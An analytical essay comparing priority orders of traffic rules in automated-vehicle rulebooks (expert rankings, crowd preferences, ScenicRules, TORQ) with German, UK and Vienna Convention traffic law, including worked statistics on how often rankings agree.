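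The same section treats blocked roads differently. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes a maneuver to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. A rulebook applies one order to both situations. If the blockage rule ranks above lane keeping, the car would cross a solid line without asking anyone, although German law reserves that decision for a person.

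Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard of driving but contains no comparable ranking. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that a vehicle passes the act's self-driving test if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally", but the act doesn't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The act also requires safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer overall.

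The UK government will use the principles to decide which vehicles to authorize. It published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, it set a 9 September deadline for comments. One draft principle is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. This lets a car use exceptions such as the one for stationary vehicles, but doesn't help it choose when every option breaks a rule.

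### Five conflicts compared

The next table compares legal requirements with the order experts wrote for the 2021 study and the choices its annotators made. It also includes the approaching pedestrians from ScenicRules. Article numbers refer to the *Convention on Road Traffic*.

| Conflict | Legal requirement | Experts' order | Crowd's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian or hitting a vehicle | Article 7: avoid endangering people and damaging property, with extra care for pedestrians. German section 1e: human life first | Avoiding the pedestrian ranks first | 29 of 34 preferred the clip in which the car hits a vehicle |
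| Center line or clearance from an obstacle | Articles 10–12: keep to your own side as far as circumstances permit, leave a wide berth when overtaking, and let oncoming traffic pass first | The correct side of the road ranks above clearance from vehicles; ordinary lane keeping ranks below clearance to the side | 14 of 14 accepted a slight stray onto the wrong side over a very close pass |
| Staying on course or keeping away from pedestrians | Articles 14 and 21: do not endanger pedestrians, and move sideways only when it is safe | Distance from pedestrians ranks first | 14 of 14 preferred staying in lane in one pair; most preferred holding course when pedestrians approached the car |
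| Yielding at a crosswalk | Article 21: approach slowly enough not to endanger pedestrians, and stop for them if necessary | No such rule | 13 to 7 between two clips |
| Speed limit or other aims | Article 13: national law must set maximum speeds, with possible exemptions for emergency vehicles | Below clearance to the side, above lane keeping | None of the published example pairs tests this |

In the collision case, all three columns roughly agree. But the other vehicle may have people in it, so the choice is not between a person and property. The experts' order protects pedestrians first, while section 1e protects human life. Both usually lead to the same choice, because a pedestrian has no car body for protection. They conflict when the car must either bump a pedestrian lightly or have a fatal crash with another vehicle. The experts' order favors the crash, which is hard to reconcile with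 the German text.

In 2019, nuTonomy's engineers suggested scoring collisions by the energy transferred to human bodies. This would match section 1e more closely if the score included people inside vehicles. Their experimental ranking, which put at-fault collisions above all others, would fit less well because section 1e refers to harm, not fault.

The experts' ranking differs most from traffic law on crossing the center line, where the crowd's judgments may agree with the law. Helou and colleagues score a wrong-side violation by how long and how far the car strays into the opposite lane. The score doesn't account for oncoming traffic or the type of line crossed, and whether the maneuver is legal depends on both. The slight stray that all 14 annotators chose could have been legal if the opposite lane was clear and drivers were allowed to cross the line.

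This suggests that the wrong-side rule could ignore crossings that the law permits, instead of using the thresholds and tolerances that researchers have proposed for such cases. A car could then move well over the line to pass an obstacle on an empty road, but crossing by a few centimeters would still count as a violation if a truck were approaching. A threshold allows the same small crossing in both situations.

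Chang and colleagues describe a recording of a Tesla entering the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, although their own starting order puts comfort below it. A court might see no conflict between comfort and law, because drivers have to keep to their side only as far as circumstances permit, and a puddle deep enough to make a car lose its grip is a safety hazard.

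The convention sets no minimum distance from pedestrians near the road. It requires drivers not to endanger them, which a driver can often do by slowing down without changing lanes. Both clips in the 2021 pair may therefore have been lawful, in which case the unanimous vote for staying in lane is consistent with the law even though it contradicts the experts. Pedestrians must also take care before stepping onto the road, and away from a crossing they must first make sure that they won't hold up traffic. This gives some legal support to the idea that viewers blamed the approaching pedestrians for the reduced distance. But the driver still has a duty not to endanger them, regardless of who reduced the distance.

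The clearest mismatch is at crosswalks. The earlier rulebook has no rule about yielding to pedestrians there, so reordering its rules cannot fix the problem. ScenicRules lacks this rule too, along with the earlier rulebook's rule about yielding to vehicles. Its rules on slowing down for pedestrians and on time to collision cover part of the duty, but a car could obey them all and still pass just ahead of someone waiting to step out. The convention protects people "about to use" a crossing as well as those already on it.

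The speed limit's low rank has no obvious basis in law. It means a car may speed to keep its distance from a parked vehicle, though this conflict should be rare because slowing down usually makes both rules easier to follow. A more serious fault is that none of the experts' 14 rules requires a car to make progress. The convention forbids drivers to hold up traffic by driving too slowly without good reason, but a car that stopped for no reason on an open road would break none of the 14 rules.

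### Why the crowd data are a weak test of legality

The 2021 clips contain no traffic lights or stop signs, so they can't be used to test the highest levels of the legal order. The lane-keeping rule is a poor substitute for the law on road markings because it also penalizes legal crossings. If viewers accept a crossing, the score doesn't show whether they tolerated an offense or approved of a normal lane change. An order fitted to these votes could rank lane keeping low because most crossings in the clips were harmless. A car using that order would then give little priority to obeying solid lines.

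A rule's rank also matters only when rules conflict, so a lawful ranking and an unlawful one would lead to the same choice on many pairs of clips, and high accuracy reveals little about the few pairs where they differ. Forced choices make this worse. Under the convention, a driver facing a conflict should usually slow down and, if necessary, stop. If neither clip shows a car doing so, viewers can only choose between two responses that a court might reject.

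The annotators' driving experience was North American, and the United States is not a party to the 1968 convention. American drivers are familiar with the convention's general duties, but U.S. rules differ on details such as turning at a red light. A proper test would compare the rankings with the law of the place the clips represent.

Helou et al. and Chang et al. compared their rule orders only with crowd labels, not with traffic law. In principle, the ScenicRules search could have moved the rules for staying on the correct side of the road and within the drivable area below lane centering if the votes in a scenario favored that.

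Researchers could use the existing clips to measure how well the rankings agree with traffic law. Traffic lawyers would judge whether each trajectory is legal under a named traffic code, without seeing the votes. In pairs with one lawful and one unlawful trajectory, a rulebook should always rank the lawful one higher. Researchers could also use the votes on those pairs to measure how often people prefer illegal driving, the concern raised by the rolling stop example. The crowd's preference could decide between two lawful trajectories. If both are unlawful, the lawyers would have to say which offense is worse, and they might well disagree.

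### Ranking legal rules by how binding they are

Some researchers have tried to take priorities from the law itself. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, consider a car that complies with British rules and has to be adapted for the United States. They give each legal rule a number for how binding it is:

- 4 for mandatory requirements and prohibitions
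- 3 for desirable requirements
- 2 for recommendations
- 1 for permissions

A second number records which country the rule comes from. If two rules conflict, the more binding one takes precedence, and if they tie, the destination country's rule does. Britain requires driving on the left and the United States on the right. Both rules are rated 4, so the adapted car drives on the right. Britain also prohibits turning at a red light, a rule rated 4, while the US rule permitting certain turns on red is rated 1. The car keeps the British prohibition and waits. Waiting may annoy the drivers behind, but it is lawful in both countries because the US rule doesn't require the turn.

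The method suits designers who are comparing two legal codes, but its numbers would make a poor priority order for a moving car because they reflect how strictly a rule binds rather than how much harm a violation does. For example, displaying a rear number plate gets a 4, while keeping a safe following distance gets a 3. If a solid line also counted as a prohibition, a car using this order would follow dangerously close rather than touch the line.

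Veer and colleagues used the law more narrowly. Their 2022 planner ranks avoiding collisions first, not crossing solid lane lines second and not crossing dashed ones third, and they justify ranking solid lines above dashed ones by "common traffic laws". In their simulations, a stationary car blocks the lane ahead. If there is a gap in the next lane, the planner crosses the dashed line. If another car fills that lane, the planner crosses the solid line and drives along the shoulder. If its own car is moving slowly enough to stop, the planner stops and breaks only a rule about minimum speed. Each of these choices seems legally defensible.

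The rest of the order is less consistent with traffic law. Crossing a dashed line is normally legal when the way is clear, but the planner ranks it as worse than speeding. The version for intersections also ranks it as worse than running a stop sign, so a car that had to choose would run the stop sign rather than make a lawful lane change. The two intersection tests don't involve this choice, so they could not have revealed the problem. The experts in the 2021 study also penalized legal lane crossings, but they ranked that rule last, where it does less harm.

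Writing the law as logical formulas can prevent mistakes like these, because a formula can include the conditions under which a maneuver is legal. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this work. Researchers have translated parts of German highway law and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic, usually starting with a small part of the code because translating all of it is laborious. One planner in the survey removes any maneuver that breaks a rule it has detected, so it won't change lanes to overtake in a no-passing zone. Such a filter works well until an obstruction blocks the only lane. Manas and colleagues point to rulebooks for this kind of conflict.

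Even the rules for a single road marking can be hard to translate into code. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, collected 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. They asked GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, to turn each rule into Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. In their best method, the model first identified who may or may not do what, then described the traffic scene that the rule assumes, and then wrote the code. It translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly this way, compared with 12 when it worked directly from the original wording. Newer models may do better.

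One of the rules forbids drivers to overtake by using the oncoming lane where a solid line separates the two directions. It doesn't forbid overtaking within the lane, and a correct translation has to keep that difference. The 2021 rulebook has one lane-keeping score where German courts needed 20 rules, and that score treats solid and dashed lines the same. This loss of detail may explain some of the apparent disagreement about priorities.

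### Can a crowd stand in for the careful driver?

The annotators judged which car drove more reasonably, and courts often judge drivers by a similar standard. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes the "careful and competent" driver as Britain's legal benchmark for human driving, and the 2024 act applies the same benchmark to automated vehicles.

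There is a good case for using a crowd to help define this driver. Lay people already apply the standard in some courts, as jurors or magistrates. The law also depends on phrases such as "sufficiently wide", and the views of experienced drivers are evidence of what those phrases mean on an ordinary street. A car that follows shared expectations is easier for others to predict, which is a safety benefit. Outsiders can also examine published votes more easily than the private judgment of a manufacturer's engineers.

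The case against it is that the legal standard describes how people ought to drive, so rolling through stop signs is illegal even if most drivers do it. When the UK government (2022) proposed the standard for self-driving vehicles, it described a competent and careful driver as "safer than the average human driver". A ranking that reproduced the average driver's priorities would fall short of that standard.

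However, people may judge more strictly than they drive. Someone who often speeds can still choose the slower car when comparing two clips, and a majority vote removes some individual bad habits. The majority votes could therefore reflect better driving than the typical annotator's own. Nobody can tell from the votes alone, because the annotators never had to say what they thought the law required or how they would have driven.

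The annotators also worked alone, watching two short clips and clicking on one, whereas jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive an explanation of the law and discuss the case before they reach a verdict. The annotators had the benefit of hindsight too, which a court should set aside when it judges a driver.

On balance, the crowd is most useful where the law calls for judgment. Votes can help decide how much room is enough when passing a parked car, or how slow is too slow. They should not influence whether a car stops for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, because lawmakers have already decided that. The crowd would still have a large role, since clearance from other vehicles is among the most common sources of conflict in the 2021 data.

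The British government chose a slower method, deliberative research, to consult the public on its safety principles. Participants in this kind of research usually receive information and discuss it before giving their views. DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research carried out the work, according to the British insurance brokers' association (BIBA, 2026). These discussions can help researchers explore what people mean by careful driving, but they don't produce the thousands of comparisons needed to fit a priority order.

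A clip survey could borrow from this approach. One group of viewers would choose the more reasonable car, as in 2021. A second group would read the relevant traffic rules and then choose the car more likely to have a careful and competent driver. If both groups gave nearly the same answers, the existing votes would be better evidence of the legal standard than they now appear. If the answers differed mainly on certain rules, such as speed limits or solid lines, engineers would know which priorities not to take from viewers' votes.

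## Do the rankings agree with each other?

Two rankings can agree on the order of the rules or on which trajectories are best, but one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee the other. Rankings with the same order can lead to different choices of trajectory if they use different measures of violation. It is also possible for two opposite orders to lead to the same choice on every clip in a dataset.

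Kendall's rank correlation, a standard statistic for comparing rankings, measures the first kind of agreement. It takes every pair of rules that both rulebooks contain, subtracts the number of pairs ranked in opposite orders from the number ranked the same way, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and fully reversed rankings score −1.

### Comparing the orders rule by rule

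The experts' 2021 rulebook has 14 rules, and the ScenicRules starting order has 15, not counting progress and comfort. They share 12 rules. The experts' rulebook also has rules on yielding to vehicles and clearance from parked cars, while ScenicRules adds lane centering and two rules on time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit someone if it kept its speed.

The table compares seven of the shared rules, which cover the first four ScenicRules groups. The last column gives the order that Xiao and colleagues used in the case studies of their TORQ paper.

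| Rule | Experts' rank (of 11) | ScenicRules group (of 5) | TORQ paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions with vulnerable road users | 1 | 1 | No separate rule |
| Avoid collisions with vehicles | 2 | 1 | No separate rule |
| Stay in the drivable area | 3 | 2 | Below pedestrian clearance, above lane keeping |
| Drive on the correct side of the road | 7 | 2 | No such rule |
| Keep clear of pedestrians off the road | 4 | 3 | Top (one rule for all pedestrians) |
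| Keep clear of pedestrians on the road | 4 | 3 | Top (one rule for all pedestrians) |
| Stay in lane | 11 | 4 | Second-lowest class |

Seven rules make 21 pairs. The experts' order and the ScenicRules order agree on 16 pairs and disagree on two. The other three pairs are each within a single ScenicRules group, so the group order doesn't rank them. The experts also left one of these unranked, the pair of pedestrian clearances. On the 18 pairs that both orders rank, the agreement is 89%, and Kendall's measure is (16 − 2)/18, or 0.78.

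This overstates how similar the orders are. In 10 of the 16 agreements, a collision rule ranks above some other rule, as almost any designer would choose. The orders agree on six of the other eight pairs.

Both reversals concern pedestrian clearance and driving on the correct side of the road. The experts put clearance first. ScenicRules has the opposite order, because its road compliance group, which includes the correct-side rule, ranks above its safety-enhancing group, which includes pedestrian clearance.

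The reversal would matter on a narrow street with a pedestrian at the edge of the road, if the car had to either cross the center line or pass too close to the pedestrian. A car following the experts' order would cross the line, while one following the ScenicRules order would stay on its own side.

The other five shared rules are acknowledging vulnerable road users, keeping to the speed limit, and keeping clear of vehicles in front, on the left and on the right. If these rules belong to the lower groups, as the group descriptions suggest, they add 19 agreements and one more reversal, between acknowledging vulnerable road users and driving on the correct side. All three reversals would then be about whether a car should cross onto the wrong side of the road for a pedestrian's sake.

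Anyone can extend the count to all 66 pairs of the twelve rules. ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems* points users to two text files with complete orders, one for scenarios with vulnerable road users and one for scenarios without. But Chang and colleagues call their group orders reference baselines and expect users to change them. They did so themselves when they fitted a separate order to each scenario.

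### The order in the TORQ paper

Xiao and colleagues used eight rules. Pedestrian clearance ranks first and minimum speed last. Lane keeping and comfort share the class just above minimum speed. The other four rules, which cover the drivable area, maximum speed, clearance from parked vehicles, and clearance from moving vehicles, rank above that class.

Six of the eight rules match rules on the experts' list, if clearance from moving vehicles and clearance from pedestrians each count as one rule. These six rules form 15 pairs, and the paper's worked scenarios determine which rule ranks higher in nine of them. Seven of those nine rankings agree with the experts'. An eighth agrees only in part, because the experts ranked clearance at the sides above lane keeping but did not rank clearance in front against lane keeping.

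In the ninth, Xiao and colleagues rank pedestrian clearance above staying in the drivable area, while the experts and ScenicRules do the opposite. This is surprising because the TORQ paper and the Reasonable Crowd study appeared in the same year and share four authors.

The reversal probably arises because the TORQ case studies have no separate rule against collisions. Their clearance score rises as the gap to a pedestrian shrinks, and a car that hits someone breaks the same rule. The clearance rule therefore covers two rules on the experts' list, the ones ranked first and fourth. If it ranked below the drivable-area rule, the car would hit a pedestrian to avoid putting a wheel on the sidewalk. A rule's rank depends partly on which other rules are on the list, so this reversal is weak evidence that the two teams had different priorities.

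An order can also conflict with its designers' own judgment. In one scenario, a pedestrian has just gotten out of a parked vehicle that the car needs to pass. Under the printed order, the best trajectory stops behind the parked vehicle and breaks only the minimum-speed rule. Xiao and colleagues remark that this might not be desirable, so they relax lane keeping and comfort as well. The car then passes slowly and leaves its lane slightly, with a lane-keeping score of 0.058. Their order ranks this trajectory below stopping, because lane keeping outranks minimum speed.

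### How often two rulebooks pick the same clip

The published accuracies limit how often the experts' rulebook and the ScenicRules rulebook can choose the same trajectory. Suppose one model matches the crowd label on a share p of the pairs and another on a share q. Each pair has only two trajectories, so the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If both are right on a share c, then

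agreement = c + (1 − p − q + c) = 1 − p − q + 2c.

The share c is at most the smaller of p and q. It is at least p + q − 1, because the two models' errors together cover at most a share (1 − p) + (1 − q) of the pairs. The agreement therefore lies between p + q − 1 and 1 − |p − q|.

The experts' rulebook, with a decision tree to fill its gaps, was right on 78.4% of the pairs, and the ScenicRules starting order was right on 80.9%. They must therefore agree on between 59.3% and 97.5% of the 1,682 pairs, and choose different clips on between about 42 and about 685. These limits still hold if one rulebook leaves some pairs unranked and those pairs count as errors, since a missing choice can't raise the agreement and doesn't change how often both are right.

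This is a wide range. The two rulebooks would agree on about 68% of the pairs if their errors were independent. The real figure is probably well above that, because they share most of their rules and much of their order, and so should make many of the same mistakes.

Nobody appears to have published how often the rankings agree, although it would be easy to measure. The ScenicRules software can compare two trajectories under any order of the rules, and it distinguishes ties from pairs that are incomparable under the rulebook. A researcher could separate the pairs that the rulebooks rank in opposite orders from those where only one rulebook ranks one clip above the other. Computing the violation scores is the slowest step, but ScenicRules stores the scores for each trajectory, so testing a second order on the same rules would add little time.

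### Opposite orders that fit every judgment

Different orders can reach similar accuracy because the order doesn't affect which clip wins in many pairs. In another of Xiao and colleagues' scenarios, the first trajectory scores 0.01 on pedestrian clearance, 0.23 on lane keeping and 0.22 on clearance from moving vehicles, where lower is better. The second scores 0.124 on lane keeping and zero on the other two, but it also breaks the minimum-speed rule. The second trajectory is better on all three of the rules scored for the first, so it wins however those three are ordered. The first could win only if minimum speed ranked above all of them, and the experts' rulebook has no such rule.

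A pair of clips can test whether pedestrian clearance should rank above the correct side of the road only if those two rules favor different clips and the clips tie on collisions and on the drivable area. Violations of pedestrian clearance are rare in the Reasonable Crowd clips, so this difference, the clearest between the two orders, can have only a small effect on their accuracy.

Even two completely opposite orders can match every judgment. In this invented example, viewers judge four pairs of clips, and the table compares the chosen clip with the rejected one in each pair.

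| Pair | What the rejected car does | Correct side: chosen clip is | Pedestrian clearance | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosses the center line to give a pedestrian more room | better | worse | better |
| 2 | Stays in its lane but passes closer to a pedestrian | tied | better | tied |
| 3 | Crosses the center line for no reason | better | tied | better |
| 4 | Drifts into the next lane in its own direction | tied | tied | better |

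An order that ranks the correct side first, pedestrian clearance second and lane keeping third matches all four choices. The reverse order also matches all four. The two orders disagree on every pair of rules, so Kendall's measure is −1, yet they always lead to the same choice of clip.

The judgments rule out any order with pedestrian clearance at the top, since it would get pair 1 wrong. But they can't show whether staying on the correct side or lane keeping matters more. Crossing the center line also means leaving the lane, so the two rules never favor different cars in these clips.

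The orders would disagree on a fifth pair, in which one car moves into an empty lane going the same way to give a pedestrian more room and the other stays in its lane. Neither car is on the wrong side of the road, so the first order ranks the lane change higher because of the pedestrian, while the second ranks staying in the lane higher. An engineer who compared only the accuracies on the first four pairs would not see that the choice of order affects such an ordinary maneuver.

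### Same name, different rule

Two rulebooks may rank clips differently because they score a rule of the same name differently, not because their priorities differ. For lane keeping, ScenicRules counts the time steps at which any part of the car is outside its lane. Xiao and colleagues use the root mean square of the distance by which the car is outside its lane, taken over the whole trajectory.

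Suppose each clip has 100 time steps. Car A is 20 cm over the line for 20 steps, and car B is 80 cm over for five. ScenicRules counts the steps over the line, so A scores 20, B scores 5, and B is better. The other wording uses the average squared distance, which is 0.008 m² for A and 0.032 m² for B, so A is better. So even if two rulebooks rank lane keeping in the same place, the better car could depend on how each one words the rule.

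Speed limits can cause the same problem. ScenicRules uses only the highest speed above the limit, while the experts' score also grows with the time spent above it.

Wording may also explain part of the reversal between pedestrian clearance and the correct side. The experts' rule requires more distance from a pedestrian as the car's speed increases, while ScenicRules uses a fixed distance and covers speed mainly through its separate rule on time to collision. A car that creeps harmlessly past a pedestrian may therefore break the ScenicRules clearance rule but not the experts' rule. It makes sense to rank a rule lower if it penalizes harmless passes, so the two teams could care equally about pedestrians and still rank the rules differently.

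Differences in wording can matter. When Chang and colleagues reworded the correct-side rule, almost 70 choices changed, more than the 42 or so on which the two rulebooks must differ.

To separate the two causes, researchers could run four rulebooks covering the 12 shared rules, one for each combination of a team's order and a team's wordings. Changing only the order would show how many choices depend on priorities, and changing only the wordings would show how many depend on measurement. The ScenicRules software can already run both orders with its own wordings, but someone would have to program the experts' wordings. If most of the differences came from the wordings, asking the public to rank the rules would not resolve them. Researchers would instead have to show people clips like those of cars A and B and ask which car's lane departure was more serious.
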